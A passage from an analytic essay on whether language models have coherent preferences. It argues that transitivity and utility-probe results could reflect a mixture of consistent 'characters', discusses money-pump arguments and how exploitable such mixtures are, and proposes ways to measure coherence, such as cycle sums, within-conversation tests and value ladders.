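They also looked for utilities inside the models. They gave a model the text of one outcome at a time, recorded its internal activity, and trained a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activity) to predict the outcome's average utility and variance. For the smallest model they show, Llama 3.2 1B, the probe did little better than chance. For Llama 3.3 70B, it predicted the model's choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices.

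This is good evidence that larger models represent how desirable an outcome is, and that their answers don't depend only on a question's wording. But it doesn't show that there is only one set of values. If each character's utilities are a weighted sum of the same internal activity, so is their average across characters. A probe trained on pooled choices could therefore predict that average without corresponding to any one character.

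Another experiment asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This supports the fitted ranking, because it predicts behaviour outside forced choice, but a mixture of characters could produce the same result. If one character supplied 60 per cent of the answers, it would decide the majority relation, and its favourite would appear in at least 60 per cent of the open answers.

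Models' utilities also became more alike as the models got larger, even when the models came from different companies. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlapping pretraining data. Overlapping data could give models one shared set of values, but it could equally give them similar populations of characters with similar averages.

The metrics also depend on which outcomes are compared. Almost any character would prefer $500,000 to $10, or a kayak to an asteroid impact. Such easy comparisons raise confidence and accuracy and lower the cycle rate, so random triples from a varied list are a weak test. Ajayi and colleagues use a more demanding one, searching for cycles around an improved version of one option. Mazeika and colleagues, however, deliberately asked about many pairs with close utilities. If their confidence scores and triples came from these pairs, random pairs would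 have made the choices look even more coherent.

The results are strong evidence that larger models' pooled choices share a common order. They are also evidence against an even split between characters with opposite values, which would look like coin flips on all three measures. The same results could come from one value system, a dominant character with occasional rivals, or several characters that agree about most of the list.

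### GPT-5.1 on education

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the same approach to GPT-5.1 and reported even higher coherence. Twenty-three members of an expert panel first rated 48 principles for AI in education. Autenrieth then wrote three scenarios for each principle: one that follows it, one that is neutral, and one that contradicts it. GPT-5.1 compared each of the 10,296 pairs of these 144 scenarios ten times, five in each order, at temperature 1.

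The result was 99.78 per cent transitivity, or a cycle rate of 0.22 per cent, and a utility accuracy of 92.79 per cent. Autenrieth calculated the choice probabilities before testing random triples for cycles, so the cycle rate probably describes majority choices. If it came from single draws, an exactly opposite character could have given only about one answer in 450.

Much of this coherence could come from the way Autenrieth built the list. Suppose every character ranks all the scenarios that follow a principle above all the neutral ones, and all the neutral ones above those that contradict a principle, but chooses at random within each group. About two thirds of the pairs compare scenarios from different groups, and all characters agree on these. A cycle can occur only when all three scenarios come from the same group, which happens in 11 per cent of triples. With one answer per pair, 97.3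 per cent of triples would then be transitive, and with the majority of ten answers per pair, 98.9 per cent would be. A utility function could predict about 84 per cent of the choices.

GPT-5.1 did better than this, so it probably also has preferences within the groups. But its 99.78 per cent is much less impressive compared with 97.3 or 98.9 per cent than with the 75 per cent that coin flips would give. The 7 per cent of pairs where the utilities were wrong are probably mostly ties and near-ties, because reversing two scenarios far apart in the ranking would create many cycles.

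The experts' disagreements are a more worrying example. On the emotional side of education, about 45 per cent of the experts thought AI could improve the atmosphere for learning, and about 55 per cent had fundamental concerns, such as manipulation. Autenrieth finds that GPT-5.1 takes coherent positions on such contested questions and favours emotional responsiveness.

Suppose a model's characters were divided in the same proportions as the experts, and each camp had one consistent ranking. With enough answers per pair, the majority relation would match the larger camp's ranking. A researcher would report that the model had one coherent ranking, although 45 per cent of its answers came from the smaller camp. The division would show in the choice probabilities, which would be 0.55 for the larger camp's choice wherever the camps disagreed. For contested topics, the average confidence on those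 questions would therefore be more useful than an overall transitivity score.

### Earlier measures of logical consistency

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, measured transitivity on longer lists. Their measure, s_tran(K), is the share of randomly sampled sets of K items whose pairwise judgements contain no cycle of any length. They used sets of five, which are much less forgiving than triples. Five items have ten pairs and so 1,024 possible patterns of answers, of which only 120 are rankings. A model that tossed coins would score 12 per cent. (The paper gives the number of possible patterns as 2^K, which would be only 32.)

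The definition treats a model as a function that returns one verdict for each pair, with no choice probabilities. If a model samples its verdicts, its score therefore falls quickly when characters disagree. A mix of two characters with opposite rankings would score 74 per cent if split 95/5 and 55 per cent if split 90/10. Taking the majority choice for each pair would give a score of 100 per cent in both cases.

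Liu and colleagues had ten models judge the coherence of summaries, the relevance of documents, and the order of events. The models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now very old. When they answered directly, they scored between 68 and 97 per cent. When they reasoned first, their scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task and did not change in the other. Llama 2 7B's score on summaries dropped from 88.3 to 42.6 per cent.

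Liu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning may have introduced different standards of judgement for different comparisons, which is close to the mixture explanation. If a model judges one pair of summaries by structure and the next by clarity, the combined verdicts can form a cycle even when each standard is consistent. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and ordinary noise in the reasoning would also lower the score.

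Some of the high scores for direct answers may also be misleading. Mistral 7B scored 95.1 per cent for transitivity on summaries, yet about 40 per cent of its judgements changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries. A bias towards one position may have produced much of this apparent ranking, and reasoning might lower the transitivity score simply by weakening that bias.

The study also found that models with higher transitivity agreed with themselves more often when they answered the same question ten times. Liu and colleagues conclude that transitivity is a useful stand-in for reliability. But some relationship of this kind follows from the arithmetic. With one draw per pair, the cycle rate among triples is exactly half the chance that two answers to the same question differ, in each of these cases:

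- a single ranking with the same rate of slips on every pair
- two characters with opposite rankings
- any number of characters with unrelated rankings, on average

A researcher learns no more about these choosers by counting cycles than by asking one question twice. The count also can't be used to tell whether the variation comes from slips or from a change of character.

Xu and colleagues' results for language models as judges can be read in the same two ways. If each verdict was a single draw, GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate of about 4 to 8 per cent could come from a judge that exactly reversed its standards 4 to 9 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate of 21 to 23 per cent would require reversals about 30 to 36 per cent of the time. If each verdict was instead the model's most likely answer, a mixture of characters with unrelated rankings would produce a cycle rate of about 6 to 9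 per cent, which is near GPT-4-Turbo's rate but far below GPT-3.5-Turbo's. A mixture could still explain GPT-3.5-Turbo's results, but its characters' rankings would have to follow Condorcet's pattern unusually often. Noise and position bias, which Xu and colleagues propose, seem a more likely explanation.

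## Can a model made of coherent characters still be exploited?

The classic argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is that they can cost money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells a 1955 story about a dean and a job candidate. The candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank means only slightly lower pay, but prefers C to A, because C pays much more. The dean offers to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging $20 each time. The candidate willingly accepts each offer and ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can then repeat the same offers.

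Decision theorists call a chooser with cyclic preferences a money pump. A language model with such preferences would usually lose someone else's money. Buchanan and Foster warn that a counterparty could use the cycle to drain the wealth of whoever put the model in charge.

### Choosers who think ahead

The dean's scheme fails if the candidate knows all three offers in advance. The candidate can predict that they would pay to swap B for A at the last step, so accepting B means ending up with A minus the fees. They prefer C to that, so they pay once for C and then stop.

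Gustafsson responds by changing the offers. The dean first demands a small fee to let the candidate keep A. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if the candidate refuses that too, to swap A for C. The candidate would accept C at the last step, so the second offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and the candidate would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and A minus the fee, so the candidate pays, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

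Gustafsson uses this example to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, not that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. The argument assumes that the chooser knows every offer in advance and keeps the same preferences throughout. A language model may not meet either condition.

### Selling to three characters

Suppose a model has three equally likely characters, ABC, BCA and CAB, and holds A. A seller offers it C, then B, then A again, each for a fee too small to change any character's choice.

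If the model picks a character at random for each trade, two of the three would accept each swap, so the chance of completing the loop is (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30 per cent. If one character decides all three trades, the chance is zero, because each character stops at its favourite: ABC keeps A, CAB pays once to get C, and BCA pays twice to get B. A model with no preferences that tossed a coin for every trade would complete the loop one time in eight, less than half as often as a model that picks among three consistent characters for each trade.

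A seller can repeat each refused offer until the model accepts it. The table shows what happens if the seller keeps going through the same cycle of offers.

| Who decides | Full loop in three offers | Fees per 100 offers in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three characters throughout | 0% | At most 2 in total |
| A new one of the three for each offer | 30% | 67 |
| ABC or CBA, equally likely for each offer | 12.5% | 50 |
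| Coin tosses | 12.5% | 50 |
| ABC, with slips on 10% of offers | 8% | 25 |

How easily a seller can exploit the model therefore depends on how long each character lasts. Suppose that after each offer the model keeps its current character with probability s, and otherwise draws again from all three. The chance of a full loop in three offers is then

4(1 − s)(2 + s) / 27

This is 19 per cent when s is 0.5 and 4 per cent when s is 0.9. When characters last long enough to reach their favourites, the model pays an average of one fee per new draw, so the seller's income depends on how often the character changes. Extra offers between changes earn the seller nothing.

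The third row of the table shows that the seller can exploit the model without a majority cycle. Mixing the rankings ABC and CBA can never produce one, but a model that switches between them will still pay to go round the loop. Two options are enough, because if one character prefers A and the other prefers B, the model may pay to swap A for B and then pay again to swap back.

A tendency to choose the option listed in a particular position could have the same effect without any change of character, if the seller always lists the swap in that position. Buchanan and Foster found this tendency in models whose choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. It would probably affect only choices between options that the model valued almost equally, but the seller needs just two such options.

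### Is anyone being irrational?

The philosopher Hedden defends people who fall for money pumps by comparing the stages of a person's life to the players in a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does what is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. We don't call the players irrational, so Hedden sees no reason to call the stages irrational either. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things. If a person's preferences stay the same, all the stages want the same thing and should be able to coordinate.

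This reply works for a person with constant cyclic preferences, but not for a model whose character changes between trades. Those characters have different preferences, so Hedden's comparison fits them well.

In Gustafsson's revised scheme, suppose ABC is deciding whether to pay a fee to keep A, and knows that the model will draw a new character for each later offer. If ABC refuses, the model has at most a two-in-nine chance of ending with A. It is therefore sensible for ABC to pay a small fee to protect its favourite, and nothing is wrong with its ranking.

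Gustafsson also says that losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't necessarily show that you are irrational. A model that receives each offer in a separate conversation doesn't know about the other offers, so its losses don't show that its preferences are irrational. Its owner still loses the money, which is what worries Buchanan and Foster.

### Three ways to combine the same characters

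So far a random draw has decided who answers. The same three characters could also vote, or trade only when they all agree.

| Rule | Each swap in the loop | Full loop in three offers | Resulting pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Always accepted | 100% | Cyclic preferences |
| New random draw each time | Accepted two thirds of the time | 30% | Variable choices |
| Unanimous consent | Always refused | 0% | Gaps in preference |

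Majority vote is the most exploitable rule. One of Gustafsson's examples of cyclic preferences is a dedicated democrat who always prefers whatever most people prefer. A mixture of characters that answers immediately at temperature 0 in effect does the same. It would pay for every swap without the seller having to repeat an offer.

The unanimity rule comes from *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019), which illustrates it with a committee choosing a pizza. One of the two members cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will add either topping to a plain pizza, but it will never swap one topping for the other. It isn't indifferent between them, because an indifferent chooser would accept a free swap in either direction.

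No seller can use such a committee as a money pump. Every trade it accepts leaves each member at least as well off as before, so it can't end up back at A with less money, which would make every member worse off. Wentworth also argues the converse, that for any chooser whose preferences have no cycles among a finite number of options, some committee of this kind would make the same choices.

One reader objected that people who talk about subagents in the mind mean more than incomplete preferences. Wentworth agreed that behaving like a committee is different from being built like one, but conjectured that evolution would rarely produce the behaviour without the structure. That conjecture is about evolved systems, and it doesn't show that a language model with gaps in its preferences contains several characters.

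A developer could approximate unanimity in a language model by asking about each swap ten times in separate conversations and trading only if all ten answers were yes. The three-character model would then accept each swap in the loop only 1.7 per cent of the time. But the rule would also block good trades. If every character wanted a swap but gave the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, the model would refuse it 40 per cent of the time.

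### Can a seller exploit the gaps?

*Money-Pump Arguments* extends the argument to gaps in preference. Suppose a chooser has no preference between A and B, and subtracting a small fee from A doesn't create one. A seller offers B in exchange for A, and then A minus the fee in exchange for B. Neither swap goes against the chooser's preferences, so it might accept both and end up where it started, minus the fee. Wentworth's committee would refuse both swaps, but a chooser that decided at random when it had no preference could easily lose money.

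Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that the chooser need not accept both swaps. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it would refuse A minus a fee. If its strict preferences are transitive and it knows the offers in advance, this policy never requires it to act against a preference. The policy is less useful to someone with cyclic preferences. After giving up A for C, the job candidate would have to refuse B despite preferring it to C.

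Gustafsson has a longer scheme meant to force a chooser with gaps to pay. But it relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options still available affect which choice is rational. At the last step of the scheme, the chooser has already turned down B and must choose between B minus a fee and A. Because B is no longer available, Gustafsson thinks it would not be irrational to take B minus a fee. Thornley's policy violates this principle by taking past refusals into account.

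The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the principle amounts to assuming choosers have no memory. That goes slightly too far, since a person could remember an old offer and still treat it as irrelevant. But a language model that receives each offer in a new conversation has no memory of the earlier ones, so it can't follow Thornley's policy unless someone gives it a record of what it has turned down.

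### Would the committee sign a contract?

Four years later, Wentworth withdrew the claim that such a committee does nothing wrong. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that the members could all do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

In their example, which is also about pizza, John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. They receive random offers to swap toppings, and either of them can veto any swap. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, although both would rather have pepperoni.

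Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract that randomly decides whether each gives up his veto. With the right probabilities, they would end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both gain on average. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a committee has a reason to keep signing such contracts until it acts like a single chooser with a utility function.

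With only A, B and C available, our three characters would gain nothing from such a contract, because they disagree about every pair. If we add a slightly improved version of A, they all prefer it to A but still disagree about how it compares with B, so a contract could help. Characters that appear in separate conversations can't negotiate a contract, but Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer or a training process could achieve the same result by adjusting the preferences beforehand.

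Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, disputes their conclusion. He proves that a chooser can keep the gaps in its preferences and still avoid every sure loss and every missed sure gain. The chooser looks ahead at the available plans and rules out those that are worse than another, along with any that were worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. He compares this chooser to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have chosen the water.

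A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this still completes the preferences, only at the start. The objection seems right about behaviour after the first step, when the chooser may act exactly as if it had a complete ranking. But Petersen is also right that either plan was acceptable beforehand, so choosing one doesn't reveal a hidden preference.

The two results are compatible because Wentworth and Lorell's committee judges each swap on its own, whereas Petersen's chooser plans ahead and considers earlier alternatives. Gaps are therefore much safer for a chooser that can see the whole series of offers.

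### One conversation or many separate calls

Within one conversation, whether a model can be exploited depends mostly on whether its current character has a consistent ranking. If the ranking is consistent and stays the same throughout, a seller can collect at most a few fees before the model reaches its favourite option. The earlier offers are also still in the context, so the model could detect that it was about to buy back something it had just paid to give up. The main risk is that the character changes partway through.

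Many companies instead send a model thousands of separate requests. Consistent characters then offer little protection, because each request may get a different character. At temperature 0, a transitive majority relation is enough to prevent a money pump if the order and wording of the options don't affect the answers. At temperature 1, the model must also make the same choice nearly every time. If it chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time, a seller who keeps offering to swap them will collect a fee on almost half of the offers, even if the majority relation is transitive.

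Passing the trading history from one request to the next would make separate calls more like a single conversation. A developer could also enforce Thornley's policy with ordinary software that keeps a list of refused options and blocks any trade for something worse than one of them. The software would need a fixed ranking, so the developer would first have to choose which character's ranking to use.

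## How should coherence be measured if a model may hold several characters?

Suppose one model has three equally likely characters with Condorcet's rankings, and another is the noisy cyclic chooser with the same averages. If a researcher asks every question in a new conversation, both models have the same choice probabilities and the same cycle rate, which is 33 per cent with one answer per pair. More answers of the same kind won't distinguish the two models. To do that, the researcher has to keep more of the information in the answers, ask in a different way, or choose different options.

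### Cycle sums beside cycle rates

The easiest improvement, which needs no new data, is to publish the cycle sum of each triple that forms a cycle, along with the share of triples that do. Two models might both have majority cycles in 2.5 per cent of triples, with sums around 1.7 for the first model and 2.5 for the second. A fixed mixture of consistent rankings could explain only the first model's cycles.

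The usual conditions for the bound still apply, and the comparison takes more trials than most studies use. With 20 trials per pair, a sum has to reach about 2.3 before chance is an unlikely explanation. Detecting a true sum of 2.2 four times out of five would take about 100 trials per pair. Wasson and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probabilities directly, but they had to leave out Anthropic's models, which don't provide them.

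When a long list of options produces thousands of triples, some will have high sums by chance, and a researcher who reports only the highest will overstate the evidence against a mixture. One solution is to use half of the answers to find triples with high sums and the other half to recalculate those sums.

A low sum hardly counts in favour of a mixture, since the noisy cyclic chooser also stays within the limit.

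### All three choices from one character

The two models differ in which answers occur together. If a character lasts for a whole conversation, a researcher can ask about A and B, B and C, and C and A in the same conversation and record the three answers as a set. Each of the three consistent characters always gives a transitive set. The noisy cyclic chooser produces a cycle in a third of conversations if noise affects each answer separately, and in half of them if it answers each whole conversation either by its cycle or at random.

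| | Three characters, each lasting a whole conversation | Three characters, with a new draw for every answer | Noisy cyclic chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle sum, separate conversations | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Cycle rate, separate conversations | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Cycle rate, one conversation | 0% | 33% | 33% |

The difference is large enough to show up quickly, because the noisy cyclic chooser would complete eight conversations without a cycle only 4 per cent of the time. Occasional errors don't invalidate the comparison either, since a consistent character that answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time produces a cycle in 9 per cent of conversations.

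The method depends on the character lasting. If the model keeps its character after each answer with probability s and otherwise redraws it, as in the trading example, the cycle rate within a conversation is

(1 − s)(3 + s) / 9

The cycle rate is 4 per cent when s is 0.9 and 19 per cent when s is 0.5. When s is 0, it is one third, and the consistent characters look exactly like the cyclic chooser. If the cycle rate falls sharply when the questions are asked in one conversation, that is therefore evidence for lasting, consistent characters. A rate that stays high could mean either cyclic preferences or characters that change too fast for this test to detect.

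A character probably doesn't fade much over three short questions. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models played students with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Observers' ratings of the strongest personas fell by 4.0 points on a 36-point scale in unscripted conversations, but by only 0.1 in scripted ones, which are closer to a fixed list of questions.

However, those models had instructions to play a particular person. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* tested whether a model's answers within one session fit together like one person's, by checking for the correlations between values that psychologists find in people. Standard prompts didn't produce these correlations. So without instructions to play someone, a model may not settle on a single humanlike character just because the conversation continues.

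### Copying earlier answers

A model can also give transitive answers by making its third answer consistent with its first two. If the noisy cyclic chooser did this 90 per cent of the time whenever its first two answers implied a third, its cycle rate within a conversation would fall from 33 to 3 per cent, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it had consistent characters.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how an earlier answer affects a later one in 22 open-weight models. The questions came in pairs, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own first answer and recorded how much this changed the probability that the model would answer "Yes" to the other question. The average change was between 6 and 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and 71 points in the smallest Qwen3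 model.

In 15 of the 22 models, an earlier "Yes" made a second "Yes" less likely for most pairs of questions. Some of this may be reasonable, since a "Yes" to one question can be a reason to say "No" to another. But in one model, the share of pairs in which an earlier "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely rose from 12 to 81 per cent when only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) changed. Earlier answers could therefore create cycles in some models and remove them in others.

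On the role-play account, an earlier answer should affect later ones because it narrows the range of characters. Armstrong's results suggest a simpler mechanism. Removing the same single direction from a model's internal activity for every topic eliminated at least 83 per cent of the earlier answer's effect. If that answer had mainly identified a character, its effect would probably have depended more on the question's topic. However, the experiment used yes-or-no questions with inserted answers, and a model might respond differently to choices it had made itself.

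*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models tend to stick with an earlier answer when they can see it. This tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The answering model then changed the answer 33 per cent of the time when it could see it and 31 per cent when it couldn't.

Changing the order of the questions is a simple check for copying. If each character persists across the questions, the model will choose C over A two thirds of the time, whether that question comes first or last. A noisy cyclic chooser that always makes its third answer consistent with its first two will choose C over A two thirds of the time when that question comes first, but only 41 per cent when it comes last.

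### Separate continuations from a shared opening

A better remedy is to ask each of the three questions in a separate copy of the same conversation, so that no answer can influence another. The researcher starts the conversation with something that might bring out a character, such as a request to describe a good week, and copies it after the model replies.

An opening can leave several characters possible, just as the answers in Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions left several objects possible. Suppose the opening raises one character's probability from a third to 80 per cent and lowers the other two to 10 per cent each. The cycle rate among the continuations then falls only from 33 to 17 per cent.

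A researcher can measure how much an opening determines a model's choices by asking the same question in two continuations of that opening. If the opening fixes one of the three consistent characters, the two answers always match. The noisy cyclic chooser's answers match only 56 per cent of the time, because nothing in the opening affects its choice. Answers that match within openings but differ across them would be good evidence that something lasting underlies the choices. If answers within openings don't match more often than expected by chance, a low cycle rate can't come from a character fixed by the opening.

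The opening might also create a character that a plain question would never produce. For example, a model that has just written about saving for a house may give money more weight. Researchers could detect a large change of this kind by pooling the answers over many openings and comparing them with answers from fresh conversations. If P(AB) is 0.67 in fresh conversations and 0.9 after the openings, the two procedures aren't sampling the same mixture of characters.

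Birnbaum's method of asking every question twice would also work for language models, with two continuations sampled separately for each question. Separate sampling also avoids a concern with human subjects, who may remember their first answer.

### Naming the character in the prompt

A researcher can also tell the model which character to be and test each character's choices separately. If three prompts produce the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the answers under each prompt shouldn't form a cycle, apart from slips. If the choices under one prompt still form a cycle with a sum well above 2, that prompt hasn't produced a consistent character.

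This assumes that one prompt produces one character, and the evidence for that is mixed. *Stable Personas* (2026) repeated the same persona prompts in independent conversations. The persona accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the models' self-reports and 90 per cent in observers' ratings, while differences between conversations accounted for about 7 per cent. But the personas ranged from low to high intensity, and on any measure of this kind, the persona's share is larger when the personas differ more.

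*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) looked at features of the models' writing and got much lower figures. The assigned persona explained about half the variation for Qwen3-4B and only 17 per cent for MiniMax-M2-Her. These figures concern style, so they don't show that the characters' rankings were equally unstable.

*PICon* (2026) comes closer to what a test of choices needs because it asked simulated people the same basic questions in two separate sessions. Average consistency scores were 0.92 for DeepPersona, 0.55 for Character.ai, and 0.31 for a system called Consistent LLM. A prompt or product name does not guarantee consistency, so researchers should repeat each question under the same prompt before interpreting any cycles.

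### Twenty-four prompted profiles

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested how closely a model's choices follow the priorities stated in its prompt. They wrote 24 profiles, 23 of which had definite numerical targets. The profiles varied in the weight they gave to money, equality and the environment, and in how they divided the weight on money between the model's own earnings and its partner's. The prompts described these priorities in ordinary language.

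Three open-weight models then played three games with a scripted partner. In one game, players paid into a common fund. In another, they had to contribute enough to avoid the risk of a shared loss. In the third, they drew on a resource that could run out. The models also answered 15 sets of one-off choices taken or adapted from behavioural economics. From each profile's choices, Abels and colleagues estimated the weights that best fit them, allowing for limited planning, a tendency to repeat moves, and random lapses.

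The models followed broad priorities well. When the target for equality was at an extreme, either −1 (seeking inequality) or 1 (avoiding it), the average estimates from the games were −0.99 and 0.98. The models were much less sensitive to finer differences. Profiles with target weights of 0.33 and 0.50 on money had average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

The same prompt could also lead to different weights in different settings. A profile intended to give weight only to the environment had an estimated environmental weight of 0.985 in the game about a shared loss, but 0.423 in the game about a limited resource. In the second game, taking less can both protect the resource and raise the player's own earnings, so the choices may be weak evidence of the motive behind them. This probably doesn't fully explain the mismatches between intended and estimated weights, because across the profiles the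 estimated weights predicted new choices better than the intended weights did, even after the researchers refitted the planning and lapse parameters.

If a prompted character weighs the environment differently in different settings, its choices can form a cycle across those settings even if its ranking is consistent within each one. All three questions should therefore use the same format and the same kind of situation. Strongly contrasting characters are also safer to use than intermediate ones.

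The study doesn't show that any of the 24 profiles had transitive preferences. Abels and colleagues modeled every profile with a utility function and treated departures from it as imperfect decision-making, so their analysis couldn't have identified a character with cyclic preferences. They also used only one wording for each profile, so a paraphrase might produce different weights.

Prompted characters would be useful for checking other methods, such as the one Chawla and colleagues used to fit several rankings, though they can't show which character answers when the prompt doesn't assign one. A researcher could prompt a model to answer as three known characters in known proportions, remove the labels, and see whether the fitting method recovers them. This would be a harder test than the artificial data Chawla and colleagues used, because the model's answers would include slips, position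 effects and failures to follow instructions fully.

### Options that every character should rank alike

A researcher who doesn't know the characters can instead look for options that all of them should rank the same way. Almost anyone would prefer strong happiness to mild happiness, whatever they think of politics or art. Ajayi and colleagues built their test from such options, although they meant to measure coherence in general.

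Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 146 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list, such as a person being happy for ten minutes. Each outcome and its six variants form a seven-step "value ladder". On the happiness ladder, step 1 is a faint flicker of contentment and step 7 is happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt.

GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders by choosing between every pair of steps, judging whether each step changed only the intended property, and putting the shuffled steps in order. One hundred ladders remained after all three checks. The second check was lenient. Only nine of the 146 ladders passed it outright, and the researchers kept another 115 with inconclusive results.

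Each of 16 model configurations compared every step of each ladder with 30 fixed statements, such as one alligator being saved from death. Each comparison had 20 trials, ten in each order, at temperature 0. This gave a curve of seven choice probabilities for each ladder and fixed statement, and 3,000 curves for each configuration. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next.

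| | Correct choices within ladders | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid, without reasoning | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, without reasoning | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | – | 10.1% | 87.4% |
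| Average of all configurations | 97.3% | 59.5% | 77.2% |

When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. But only 59.5 per cent of the curves never fell. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models agree with the order of the steps but fail to apply it when the comparison includes an unrelated option. Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models they tested both ways, and lowered it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Size had no consistent effect, since GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than GPT-5.4 with and without reasoning.

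The score is stricter than it looks, because a curve fails if it falls at any of six steps. If each step had the same independent chance of avoiding a fall, a score of 59.5 per cent would mean that 92 per cent of steps did so. However, a completely flat curve passes, so a model that always chooses the alligator passes without showing any sensitivity to happiness. This probably helps Opus 4.6, which had the highest score although only 58 per cent of its curves rose significantly.

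### Why a mixture can't go down the ladder

If every character prefers step 5 to step 4, any consistent character that chooses step 4 over the fixed statement X must also choose step 5 over X. The characters that choose step 5 over X therefore include all those that choose step 4 over X. So a mixture of these characters, whatever their weights, can't choose step 5 over X less often than it chooses step 4 over X.

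If a share d of the weight prefers step 4 to step 5, only those characters can choose step 4 over X but X over step 5. The possible fall is therefore limited to their share:

P(4X) − P(5X) ≤ d

Here P(4X) is the probability of choosing step 4 over X, and d is P(45), the probability of choosing step 4 over step 5. This is the triangle inequality again, applied to step 4, step 5 and X. If characters with a combined weight of 3 per cent prefer step 4 to step 5, and the model chooses step 4 over X 70 per cent of the time, it must choose step 5 over X at least 67 per cent of the time.

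The test is much more sensitive than an ordinary search for cycles when the characters agree on the order of the steps. Among unrelated options, consistent characters can produce a cycle in which every choice has a probability of 2/3, but on a ladder they can produce almost no violations. The test can also detect a problem when the majority relation is transitive. For example, suppose a model chooses step 4 over X 90 per cent of the time and step 5 over X 70 per cent of the time. There is no majority cycle, but no fixed mixture of consistent characters who all prefer step 5 to step 4 can produce those choices.

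A fall doesn't prove that any character has cyclic preferences, because errors or a shift in the characters' weights could also produce one. If the model makes errors on 10 per cent of questions about step 4 and 30 per cent of questions about step 5, one consistent ranking gives the same 90 and 70 per cent. If the characters' weights shift by 5 percentage points between the two questions, the limit on the fall rises from d to d + 0.05. Large shifts seem less likely here than between a question about money and one about death, because adjacent steps describe almost the same situation.

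### Full reversals at temperature 0

The limit applies to choice probabilities, but Ajayi and colleagues collected answers at temperature 0, where a fall of two percentage points can appear as a full reversal. Suppose characters with 51 per cent of the weight choose step 4 over X, and characters with 2 per cent of the weight prefer step 4 to step 5. The limit allows the share that chooses step 5 over X to fall to 49 per cent. At temperature 0, the model will then always choose step 4 over X and never choose step 5 over X.

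The high accuracy within ladders can't rule this out, because it was also measured at temperature 0. If characters with 60 per cent of the weight prefer step 5 to step 4, the model will pick step 5 every time, as if all the characters agreed. So the characters that disagree may have more than 2.7 per cent of the weight, even though accuracy is 97.3 per cent.

If the characters really are unanimous, temperature 0 causes no such problem. Their underlying curve never falls, so it stays above one half after crossing it. The mixture explanation for the falling curves therefore depends on how much the characters disagree about the steps.

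Small disagreements between characters are probably not enough to explain how often the curves fell. Suppose characters with 2 per cent of the weight prefer the lower of any two adjacent steps, and the underlying choice probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1. Each step can then take the curve down through one half in at most 2 per cent of cases. With six steps and two orders, that is at most 24 per cent of curves, even if every curve went down as fast as it could at every step, which is impossible. The observed average was higher, with 40.5 per cent of curves falling somewhere.

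Some of the remaining failures may be stray answers. Replies at temperature 0 can vary between runs, especially when a model reasons first, and one fewer win in 20 trials is enough to fail a curve. The headline score counts such a dip the same as a fall from always winning to never winning. Ajayi and colleagues define a second measure that counts only statistically clear falls, but their tables of results don't include it, which makes it much harder to judge how many failures need an explanation.

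### The base model and the superposition claim

Only 10.1 per cent of GLM-4.5 Base's curves never fell, by far the lowest score. In slides about the study, Ajayi and colleagues say this result "offers strong support" for the view that base models are superpositions of many personas, from which post-training selects.

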